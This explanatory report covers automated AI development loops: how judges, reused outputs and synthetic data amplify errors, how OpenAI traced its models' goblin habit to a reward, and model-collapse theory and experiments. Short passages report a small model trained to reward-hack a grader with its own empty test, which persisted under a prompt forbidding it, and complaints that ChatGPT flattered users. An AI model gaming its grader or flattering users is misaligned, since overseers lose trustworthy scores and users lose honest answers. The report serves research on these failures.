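# Feedback loops in automated AI development: how generated changes and synthetic data can reinforce errors unnoticed, and how review gates can stop them

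## What an automated development loop does and how its errors return

In an automated development loop, software repeatedly proposes changes to an AI system, scores them, and keeps or drops each one, with every round building on the last. The change may be a newly trained model, a rewritten instruction, program code or a new test. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, trace the idea to I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" argument of 1966 and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, programs that would rewrite themselves only after proving that the rewrite helps. Instead of requiring a proof, current loops run the changed system on some tasks and keep whatever scores well, so an error that the scoring misses can pass into the next round and affect it.

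In this report, the proposer is the model or program that generates changes. A candidate is a proposed change awaiting a decision, and the incumbent is the version now in use. Promotion means replacing the incumbent with a candidate. A judge is a language model that scores outputs or changes. An error can be a false statement or a habit nobody asked for, such as when OpenAI's models began to mention goblins.

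### What a loop can change

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, so that the model's answers become more like them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying examples. A program or a judge scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

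Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while an adapter keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to them. In LoRA, a common form of adapter, a weight matrix W becomes W + αBA, where B and A are two thin matrices and α is a scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter for it with eight columns in B and eight rows in A holds about 65,500, or 0.4 per cent as many.

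Other changes do not alter the model's weights. A system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools and memory, and its harness is everything around the model (prompts, tools, memory and controlling code). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

### One round, step by step

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), from the University of Science and Technology of China and Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a loop that runs a complete round unattended. An AI agent, called the proposer, reads the current model's results, looks for a gap in the model's abilities, and plans a small data change whose success can be tested. It then writes new training examples or downloads a public dataset. A filter checks the batch's quality, origin, and contamination, meaning benchmark questions that have leaked into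 the training data.

The system then fine-tunes the model on the base data plus every batch it has retained so far, so a bad batch that gets through once stays in the training data for all later rounds. It scores the model on an anchor benchmark that never changes and on a second set of measurements that the controller may refine or make harder when progress stalls. The loop retains a batch that improves either score, provided the anchor score does not fall by more than a small tolerance. If the loop measures that fall against the previous round instead of the starting model, a tolerance of 0.3 points means the anchor score can fall by 3 points over ten rounds without any round breaking the rule.

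The system also records its confirmed conclusions and its failures in a memory, which influences the next proposal. A full round consists of proposing a change, generating data, filtering it, training on it, scoring the result and deciding whether to promote it. A loop that rewrites prompts or code applies the edit directly instead of training, but the other decisions remain.

People still do some of these jobs in many loops. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can write training tasks, describes current data production as the work of a team of people working with a coding agent. The team reads an existing suite of tasks and writes new ones, and a quality check accepts them or sends them back before any training run. The benchmark replaces the team with a single agent and keeps the same check.

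### How machines generate each kind of candidate

When the loop develops a whole model version, the proposer changes the training recipe. The system in *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) proposes changes to the data mix and training settings, launches the runs, reads the evaluations and decides what to keep. It ran four rounds on a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model over several weeks with no human in the loop.

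Adapters can be produced much faster. In *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempts a task, and after each failure a supervisor model writes a diagnosis and advice. A separate network, trained beforehand, converts that text into a LoRA adapter, which replaces the previous one before the agent tries again. The supervisor's opinion of one failed attempt therefore changes the weights the agent uses in the next.

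*Sage-Evolve-Preview* has a second, slower loop that changes its prompts. The system searches its memory for recurring failures, such as misdiagnosis or skipped validation, and drafts several small prompt edits, for instance to the planning prompt. It replays each draft on logged cases where the old prompt failed and on others where it succeeded, and adopts the best draft only if it fixes the failed cases without breaking the successful ones. These edits may not change the evaluator or the validation gates. GEPA also rewrites prompts automatically.

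*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier coding agent that modifies its own code. The new agent is a single editable program with two parts, one that solves tasks and one that rewrites both parts. The underlying language model stays frozen. Modified versions enter an archive rather than replacing a single current version. A version is more likely to become the parent of further versions if it scores high, and less likely if it already has many working descendants. A version with an undeservedly high score is therefore likely to have more descendants than it should. In the main experiments, the agents cannot edit the evaluation or the rule for choosing parents.

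Finally, tests can be candidates too. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) automatically generates benchmarks for scientific agents and refines the tasks as the agents improve, using lessons from finished tasks to design new ones.

### How common such loops are

Chen and colleagues collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, and 74 per cent of them date from 2026. Quarterly output in the core of that collection grew from single digits in early 2024 to roughly 500 papers in the second quarter of 2026. Their searches favoured recent and busy topics, so the counts are a better guide to where researchers are working than to what companies run. In nearly all the papers, an automatic signal steers the loop while a person audits the outcome. Loops that generate, validate and apply their own changes without human review are rare.

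Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, and human review has become a bottleneck. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August. People at both companies still choose the research directions, and at OpenAI they also decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. People therefore mostly set the goal and accept the result, while machines do and check much of the work in between.

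### From a wrong number to a wrong direction

Suppose the answer key for a 100-question benchmark is wrong on two questions. If a team runs the benchmark once, on a finished model, the score is off by at most two points, and the error does not carry into further development.

When the same benchmark is used inside a loop, the two questions affect every round. Whenever the model answers them correctly, the error analysis lists them as failures, and the proposer writes training examples to repair the supposed weakness. If two candidates are otherwise equal, the loop promotes the one that has learned the wrong answers. The damage can also spread beyond the two questions, because the new examples teach whatever general rule produces those wrong answers.

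*MAGNET* (Kim and Park, 2026) presents a loop of this type as a short algorithm. The loop uses one evaluation set to diagnose the last version's errors, pick the best new model, and decide when to stop. Kim and Park warn that this reuse can overfit the chosen model to the set, and they ask for the final report to use a separate held-out set, made up of test cases kept out of both training and search. This keeps overfitting from inflating the reported score, but it does not by itself correct the choices made in earlier rounds.

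A patch that passes its tests is probably good, but a coding agent may also store a lesson from it for later tasks. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that passing the tests does not establish that the stored lesson is beneficial. The survey also distinguishes three uses of a coding benchmark: supplying material for updates, selecting which updates survive, and reporting final performance. A reviewer who sees a benchmark score should ask for which of these purposes the benchmark has already been used.

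Chen and colleagues report this problem in *A-Evolve-Training*. Partway through, candidates were reaching record highs on the loop's internal score without improving an external target metric. The system detected this and began to count such highs against a candidate. It could do so only because it had an external measure to compare with the internal score.

### Four ways back into the loop

Errors return most directly through training data. If a judge model accepts a wrong answer, that answer joins the next fine-tuning set. The new model then gives that kind of answer more often, so the next batch contains more of it. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) describes such a loop as a selection process that removes the errors the judge can detect and keeps the others.

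An error can also return as an instruction. The memory in *Sage-Evolve-Preview* is meant to keep the loop from retrying failed ideas. If a good idea fails only because of bad luck in one training run, the note in memory can rule it out for the rest of the project. Prompts and skill files (written procedures that an agent loads when it needs them) can carry errors forward in the same way. Chen and colleagues observe that a mistake in a single answer disappears when the episode ends, whereas a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads. An advantage of text over weights is that a person can read it.

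When a model writes both a program and its tests, one misunderstanding can produce both a bug and a test that passes only when the bug is present. Chen and colleagues cite work on this coupling between generated tests and incorrect code. Such a test then rejects later versions of the program that are correct.

The last way errors can return is through the judge's preferences. If a judge favours confident or familiar-sounding answers, the loop produces more of them, even if nobody intends to cheat. The risk is greatest when the generator and judge share weights, since they then tend to share mistakes. Chen and colleagues report a finding by Tan and co-workers that when a model rewards itself based on its own confidence, it over-rewards the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

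### A simple model of amplification

Whether a returning error dies out or grows depends on how much of it survives a round. The simplest description, a constructed illustration and not a measurement of any real system, is:

error next round = r × error now + b

Here the error is the percentage of outputs with a particular fault. Each percentage point of error in one round leads to r points in the next, and each round adds b points from other sources.

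If r is below 1, the error settles at b / (1 − r). With r = 0.8 and b = 1 point, that is 1 / 0.2 = 5 points. A loop that starts with no error reaches 3.4 points after five rounds and 4.5 after ten. A loop that starts at 12 points falls towards the same 5, which looks to its operators like steady improvement that levels off once the easy gains have been made.

If r is above 1, the error never levels off. With r = 1.1 and b = 0, it grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, in 20 rounds, so an error of half a point becomes 3.4 points. The first round adds only 0.05 of a point, which is too small for any ordinary benchmark to distinguish from chance variation.

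A real loop has many faults at once, each with its own r. For example, arithmetic slips might start at 10 points of error and halve every round because the filter catches them, while a habit that the judge scores highly starts at 0.5 points and grows 10% each round (r = 1.1). Total error falls from 10.5 points to about 1.0 by the sixth round, then rises to 3.4 by round 20, nearly all of it from the habit. If the judge cannot detect that the habit is an error, the score on the dashboard improves throughout.

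The equation is crude, because real values of r change from round to round and no fault can exceed 100 per cent. But theory does produce recurrences of this form. In the mathematical model of *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026), the random error that a self-trained model inherits is multiplied by 1/(1 + τ) each round, where τ is a positive number that depends on the set-up. Each round also adds a new term, but this term fades away, so the random error goes to zero. The paper weighs this benefit against a drawback it calls signal forgetting.

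### What raises and lowers r

The check matters most, and it can affect r and b together. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop that generates data, has an outside verifier accept or reject each item, and retrains on the accepted items. An outside verifier can prevent model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output. In the paper's regression model, however, the estimate converges to the value the verifier treats as correct. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate reaches that value but doesn't change the value itself.

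As a simplified example of the recurrence, suppose the judge's standard for a right answer is off by 5 points, and each round closes a fifth of the distance between the model and that standard. Then r is 0.8, b is 1 (a fifth of 5), and the error settles at 5 points. More rounds or more data of the same kind cannot change that final error. Only a less biased judge or information from outside the judge can.

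The factors that Yi and colleagues say lower r include mixing fresh real data with the generated data and accumulating data across rounds. For programs that train on their own filtered output, *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) varies the filter while keeping the training method fixed, and identifies the filter's precision, the share of accepted items that are correct, as the causal factor. Strictness is different from precision, though. The paper cites earlier work in which a model wrote the tests, and requiring programs to pass every test discarded valuable training data.

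The factor r rises when the loop feeds accepted outputs back as labels, uses a judge that shares the generator's mistakes, ties rewards to confidence, or selects repeatedly on one evaluation set. Anthropic raises a larger version of this concern, that rare misalignment in present models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. In the terms used here, that is a fault with r above 1. Anthropic presents this as one possible future and has published no estimate of r.

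### Why the check sets the ceiling

Chen and colleagues conclude that the quality of the checking signal limits what a loop can achieve. They rank formal proof checkers highest, because these do not accept an invalid proof, followed by running the code and its tests, then judges and other learned scorers, and finally the model's own confidence or agreement with itself. Across the systems they survey, demonstrated improvement is stronger where the signal ranks higher, which they call a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a census of 55 loops, 53 of which are in fields on the three most checkable levels of its five-level scale.

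Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these counts could also reflect researchers' preference for fields such as code and mathematics, where results are easy to check and papers come quickly. Experiments provide better evidence. One study in the survey put models from three providers through ten rounds of self-criticism with no outside information, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55 per cent. It rose again after a single verification step at the third round.

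A loop can fail even when its check is accurate. Chen and colleagues also describe training runs for code in which the success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero, even though the reward was a simple, accurate pass or fail. A loop with an accurate check can also keep optimising a goal that is no longer the right one, and this failure does not show up in the quantities the loop tracks. According to Chen and colleagues, nobody has yet established how much outside checking a loop needs to keep improving.

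## Following one loop from start to finish: why OpenAI's models began to mention goblins

In late 2025 OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins in answers that had nothing to do with them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit from the reward that favoured it to the training data of a later model. People still decided what to train and when to release it, but the habit could return through the same routes that an error could take in a fully automated loop.

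### How the habit grew

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company did not find this alarming, and no drop in test scores indicated a fault.

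The habit may be older than GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist (2026), a blog about language, found goblins and gremlins in old ChatGPT conversations, apparently from GPT-4o onward, and noted that Tumblr users had long called themselves goblins. On that evidence, later training amplified a habit the models already had.

Users and staff saw a much larger rise with GPT-5.4, which was in use by March 2026. OpenAI investigated again and found the cause.

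### Tracing the habit to its source

Developers who notice another unexplained behaviour can follow the same steps: split the traffic by condition, compare paired outputs, audit each reward, and search the training data.

Noticing the habit depended on people reading real conversations, and artificial test questions can miss a habit of this kind. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from just before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena, a site that compares models, whose own traffic showed the rise in creature words. The post also reports the results of asking the models direct questions, ten times each. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times, and the post leaned away from training rewards as the explanation. But a question about creatures does not test whether a model brings them up unprompted. Ten samples are also too few, since a habit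 that appears in 1 per cent of answers will be missing from a set of ten about 90 per cent of the time.

Splitting the traffic gave OpenAI its first real lead. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which works through a system prompt. The one called Nerdy told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses and 66.7 per cent of "goblin" mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the average:

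Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response from outside that group. An overall average hides this difference. Suppose that a million responses contain 3,000 mentions (an invented total). The 25,000 Nerdy responses contain 2,000 of them, or 8 per hundred responses, and the other 975,000 contain 1,000, or about 0.1 per hundred. The overall average is 0.3 per hundred, so the word looks rare everywhere. If the Nerdy rate doubles and nothing else changes, the average rises to 0.5. It would also rise to 0.5 if the rate for every personality increased by two thirds, so an analyst cannot tell from the average which personalities changed.

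A difference between conditions does not establish a cause, because the Nerdy prompt itself asks for playful language and people who choose it may talk about fantasy games more often. OpenAI therefore used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. Because the task was the same, the user's choice of topic cannot explain a difference in the answers' scores.

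OpenAI then checked which reward signals scored answers with creature words higher. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored these answers higher in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets, whereas a reward unaffected by the words would do so in about half. The percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the word, since an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful in other ways too. A stricter test would replace only the word and score the answer again. Whether the word or the playfulness raised the score matters little for the model's behaviour, because training reinforces whatever the high-scoring answers contain.

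The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so it did not explain why goblins appeared in other responses. OpenAI tracked mentions over training with and without that prompt and found that both rates rose by nearly the same percentage. In the invented example, a doubling in both conditions would be a rise from 8 to 16 mentions per hundred responses with the prompt and from 0.1 to 0.2 without it, so mentions would remain just as concentrated in Nerdy responses. OpenAI concluded from the similar increases that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to other responses.

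Finally, OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### The five-step loop and the evidence for it

OpenAI summarises the mechanism as a loop of five steps. The evidence is stronger for the early steps than for the later ones.

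| Step | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed a reward for this purpose | Established |
| 2. Some rewarded answers contain a verbal tic | Creature-word answers scored higher in 76.2% of audited datasets | Established |
| 3. The tic appears more often in the model's outputs during training | Mentions rose with and without the Nerdy prompt | Rise established; the reward is the likely cause |
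| 4. Model outputs become fine-tuning data | GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data held many examples with the words | Presence established; how many came from rewarded outputs is unknown |
| 5. The model produces the tic even more readily | GPT-5.5 showed another rise, although it never launched with Nerdy | Inferred |

To establish the last step, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the creature-word examples, and compare the results. OpenAI reports no such comparison. GPT-5.5 had also started training before the company found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly, which alone could have produced another rise.

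The uncertainty affects which repair would have worked. In the recurrence from the previous section (error next round = r × error now + b), the reward adds to b, while the reuse of outputs helps determine r. Removing the reward would have been enough to make the habit fade over later rounds if r was below 1, but if r was above 1, the habit would have kept growing from the data alone until someone filtered it. The published counts don't show whether r was above or below 1, which is a good reason to repair both the reward and the data.

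### Why a habit leaves the prompt that taught it

Experiments outside OpenAI show that such a habit can stay limited to one prompt or spread beyond it, depending on what the model learned earlier. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mention a goblin. They generated these answers using the first line of the Nerdy prompt and an instruction to always include the word "goblin".

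When the training used only a specific system prompt, the habit rarely appeared under other prompts. Across three such prompts, the trained models mentioned goblins in an average of 63.8 per cent of answers under the training prompt and 0.4 per cent under others. When the researchers first trained a model on goblins with no system prompt, that stage alone produced mentions in 46.4 per cent of answers under the other prompts. The prompt-specific stage then raised the figure to 68.0 per cent, an increase of about 22 points, whereas it had added almost nothing without the earlier stage.

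Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the character a model shows when no prompt assigns it another. Training that changes the default affects behaviour under many prompts, while the effects of training under a very different persona tend to stay confined to the training prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits spread less widely when the training prompt put the model in an internal state further from its default. The correlation between this distance and how confined the habit stayed was 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other.

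This fits the goblin case if ordinary ChatGPT answers already contained some goblins before the Nerdy reward was applied, as the GPT-5.1 figures and the older conversations suggest. It also makes reusing outputs more worrying, because fine-tuning examples without the Nerdy prompt would teach the habit to the default persona. The match is not exact, because the goblin experiments taught the habit by imitation, whereas OpenAI applied its reward through reinforcement learning.

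### The repair, and why GPT-5.5 had the habit anyway

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered out training data that contained them. After employees noticed goblins in early tests of GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company also added an instruction against mentioning them.

Retiring the personality reduced how often users saw goblins mentioned, but it didn't correct the model. In the invented example, if Nerdy users had seen these mentions at the same rate as everyone else, the total would have fallen from 3,000 to about 1,030 per million responses, a drop of roughly two thirds without any change to the model's weights. OpenAI's traffic data showed a drop for GPT-5.4 at this point. Someone watching only that count could have concluded that the problem was solved while the next model was already learning the habit.

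GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the root cause, so the corrections to the reward and the data came too late for it. The same problem arises in any development loop with overlapping rounds, because a fix to the current version does not reach a successor already in training. The team then has to restart the successor's training, correct the model afterwards or suppress the behaviour. A record of which model and reward produced each training example would at least show which successors are affected.

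For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI suppressed the habit with a prompt instruction. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the instruction banned mentions of goblins, gremlins and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. It appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. The instruction did not change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes it for users who want the creatures back.

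Instructions can also fail to override training. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept every harmful request. A system prompt telling it to refuse lowered acceptance from 100 to 26.2 per cent, but the model had accepted none before this training. They also tried to confine a habit to the prompt used in training, by penalising changes in the model's behaviour when it had no system prompt. In one model trained on goblins under a generic assistant prompt, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 50.5 to 6.1 per cent, while the rate under the training prompt stayed above 60 per cent.

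### From a harmless habit to harmful ones

The same mechanism could also reinforce a harmful habit. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a forum essay from May 2026, argues that the mechanism requires no strategy or intention from the model, only a reward that favours the wrong feature and weights that the model uses in every context. Evidence for a harmful trait comes from a further experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a small model on coding problems with a grader that it could trick by supplying its own empty test. Before training, the model never did this. After training, it did so in 49.8 per cent of answers under the training prompt, and in 53.6 per cent under a prompt that expressly forbade reward hacking (raising the score by exploiting flaws in the grader).

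The goblin case does not show how often harmful traits enter real products this way. Other rewards may penalise harmful outputs, and developers look for them more carefully than for odd metaphors. The essay suggests that leakage between training conditions is probably much more common than the episodes people notice, which is plausible, but it gives no count.

Its argument about detection is stronger. Anyone could find the goblin habit by searching for a single noun, but no such keyword exists for a change in how a model frames ambiguous questions or how confident it sounds. An extreme fault can be obvious without a keyword. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how a team at OpenAI under Paul Christiano trained an earlier model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, until it steered every text towards a wedding party. Flattery is harder to detect. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI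 will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, reported that users complained in April 2025 that ChatGPT was sucking up to them, but no word list could have separated flattery from deserved praise. Some traits may leave no visible sign in the training data.

When there is no keyword to search for, a person or a judge model must label each output before anyone can split the traffic or compare pairs, and labelling errors can hide the pattern. Suppose a bad disposition is distributed like the goblins in the invented example, appearing in 8 per cent of responses under one personality and 0.1 per cent of the rest. A judge that detects it half the time and wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean responses will flag about 5.8 per cent of the first group and 2.0 per cent of the second. The ratio between the groups falls from about 80 to less than 3, and almost every flag outside the affected personality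 is a false alarm.

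## Choosing how much generated data to train on

Generated data can damage a model even without a reward like the one that encouraged the goblin habit, because any sample of a model's output leaves something out. When each round trains on the previous round's output, these losses can add up to model collapse. How much damage this does depends largely on what the loop does with its older data.

### How a model loses what it knew

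Suppose one in 1,000 requests to a medical assistant concerns a particular dangerous drug interaction. A model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 requests to train its successor. The chance that none of them concerns the interaction is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, a successor that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data will never write such a request, and no later generation can recover it. If each model in a chain trains only on a sample of 1,000 requests from the one before, the interaction has disappeared by the fifth sample in about 73 per cent of chains and by the tenth in about 84 per cent. Its average frequency across many chains is still one in 1,000, because it has become more common in the few chains where it survives.

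Besides sampling, *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists two sources of error in training: the model's limited capacity to represent the data and a tendency to favour patterns that are easy to learn. The next generation learns from output that already contains these errors and then adds more.

The loss is easiest to calculate for a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Draw n = 100 numbers from one, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The standard maximum-likelihood fit measures variance (the average squared distance from the mean) around the sample's own mean. Because that mean always sits in the middle of the sample, the fitted variance tends to be too small. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the expected value of the first fit as (n − 1)/n times the true variance,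 which is 0.99 here. When each generation sees only the previous one's numbers, the factor applies every time:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

On average over many chains, about 37 per cent of the variance is therefore left after 100 generations. A few chains that keep much more raise this average, and the median chain keeps only about 13 per cent. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias from each fit, but the median chain still falls to about 36 per cent because chance gains and losses multiply (a 10 per cent fall followed by a 10 per cent rise leaves 99 per cent). Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, use this corrected formula and cite a proof by Shumailov and co-workers that the variance shrinks to zero.

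Larger samples slow the loss of variance. If the sample starts at 100 numbers and doubles each generation, the expected variance never falls below about 98 per cent of its original value, but the tenth generation needs 51,200 numbers. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats recursive training as a random walk and derives how large the generated samples must be to prevent collapse.

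### Replace, accumulate or subsample

Kazdan and colleagues compare three ways of using data. Under replacement, each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Under accumulation, each model trains on the real data and everything generated so far. Accumulate-subsample also keeps all of this data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size, so the compute needed for training does not grow.

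In the Gaussian example with the corrected formula, accumulating data stops the collapse. The expected variance settles at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) times its true value, which is 98.4 per cent of it for n = 100, even though the share of real data in the pool shrinks towards zero.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, prove a similar result for linear regression. A linear model with d inputs learns from T real examples whose labels contain random noise of variance σ². It then labels the examples for the next model, with fresh noise of the same size. After n generations the expected test error, above the noise that no model can predict, is:

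Replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

Accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. It stays bounded because the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it enters, so its noise adds in proportion to 1/i² to the squared error. The paper also considers a training set that grows just as fast but comes entirely from the latest model. Its error grows with 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which has no upper limit. With σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, the errors are:

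| Generation | Replace | Growing set, all generated | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 |
| Limit | none | none | 0.164 |

Accumulating data keeps the error bounded, but in this model the error can still be as much as 64 per cent higher than in the first generation, which was trained only on real data.

The bound also depends on the noise being random, so that errors in different batches partly cancel. Accumulation slows the growth of a consistent error but does not bound it. Suppose every generated batch shifts the labels by the same amount b, as a judge with a fixed preference might. Putting this constant shift into the paper's formula for the fitted model gives a total shift of b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) after n generations of accumulation. That is 1.9b after ten generations and 4.2b after 100. Replacement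 would give 9b and 99b.

Later theory supports the contrast between the methods but qualifies it. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the error diverges in practically every individual chain when each model trains only on fresh generated data, but stays bounded and converges when the loop keeps all the data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Barzilai and Shamir showing that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

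### What happened in language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the theory on small language models trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset of the same size, which either replaced the old data or was added to it. They measured cross-entropy loss on held-out stories. The loss is lower when the model gives the actual next token (a word or part of a word) a higher probability.

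| Model and number of parameters | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

By generation 10, replacement had raised GPT-2's loss to 2.91. A loss of 1.82 corresponds to choosing among about 6 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.91 to choosing among about 18. Sampling at a lower temperature, which makes a model pick its most likely words more often, raised the loss much further, to 9.85.

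The slight improvement under accumulation may come partly from longer training, because the larger pool required more steps. But size alone does not explain the difference between the methods, since GPT-2's loss still rose to 2.18 when it trained on an equally large set written entirely by its predecessor. The "real" stories in this experiment also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it tests the effect of discarding the original data, not of discarding human writing.

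Kazdan and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on about 12,500 instruction examples per generation. They tested accumulate-subsample on five kinds of task, including language-model training. The method's error was between those of the other two methods and usually levelled off, but at a higher value than with full accumulation.

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, argue that accumulate-subsample best matches real practice, because the published data descriptions for Llama, GPT and Phi show developers reusing old datasets and adding new ones. They also found that models trained on one another's output can pick up concepts missing from their own data, but become more alike. Both effects are likely in a loop that uses another company's model as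 its generator.

### Why researchers still disagree

The early warnings of 2023 and 2024 mostly assumed that generated data would replace real data. *Position* (2025), a paper on what "model collapse" means, argues that this is unrealistic and that standard practice at leading laboratories avoids the most widely feared outcomes. It also finds eight definitions of collapse in the literature, which explains part of the dispute.

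*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) supports the pessimistic view, using a different definition of collapse. In the paper's regression setting, as little as one generated example per 1,000 can stop larger training sets from improving the model. A simple average shows how such a small share can matter. Suppose one measurement in 1,000 comes from a faulty instrument that reads 5 units too high, and measurements otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1. The average settles 0.005 units too high. With fewer than about 40,000 measurements, chance error is larger than this bias, but beyond that point more data from the same mixture hardly improves the average.

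This is compatible with the optimists' results, because a loop's error can stay bounded even if additional data stops improving the model. That is acceptable to developers who only want to avoid a breakdown, but not to those who count on each round to improve the model.

Turgeman and Tirer study the more realistic case where real and generated data arrive mixed and unlabelled. In their Gaussian model, every batch goes into a growing pool. They multiply the share of real data in each new batch by the batch's fraction of the pool, then add these products over all rounds. The fitted curve converges to the truth exactly when this sum grows without limit. With equal batches, any fixed share of real data is enough. The share can even shrink towards zero, but only very slowly. In round t, a share proportional to 1/log t is enough, but one proportional to 1/√t is not.

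Convergence can be very slow, though. When less than half of each batch is generated, the error in the mean shrinks at the best possible rate, and doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the squared error. With only 10 per cent real data, the paper's update rule implies that halving the squared error requires multiplying the number of rounds by about 32. A guarantee of eventual convergence is therefore of little use to a development loop that stops after 20 rounds.

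*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from a geometric analysis that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. It also cites evidence that small, fixed shares of real data do not stop collapse. The conflict with Turgeman and Tirer may come partly from the difference between a finite run and the limit, and partly from their assumption that no data is ever removed from the pool.

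There is strong evidence for keeping the real data. Accumulating data prevented runaway error in regression, Gaussian fitting and language models of several sizes. But most of these results concern average error, which can stay low while a model loses particular facts or rare cases.

### Lost facts behind fluent text

Keisha and colleagues checked directly for lost facts. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-following model, on Wikipedia text, of which the previous generation of the model had written 25, 50 or 100 per cent. After each round they tested it on 100 questions from each of five school and general-knowledge subjects.

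The study describes three stages of decline. At first the model answers accurately and in the requested format. Then its accuracy falls, but the format stays correct and the model remains confident. Finally its answers become incoherent and little more accurate than guessing. When all the training data was generated, the model reached the second stage within a few generations and went on to the third. When 25 per cent was generated, it reached the second stage only late.

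One question was what the kshatriyas and shramanas, two groups in ancient India, had jointly opposed. When half the training data was generated, the model gave the right answer with a probability of 0.875 at generation 4, but a wrong answer with a probability of 0.981 at generation 11. A check of format, fluency or confidence would have passed both answers.

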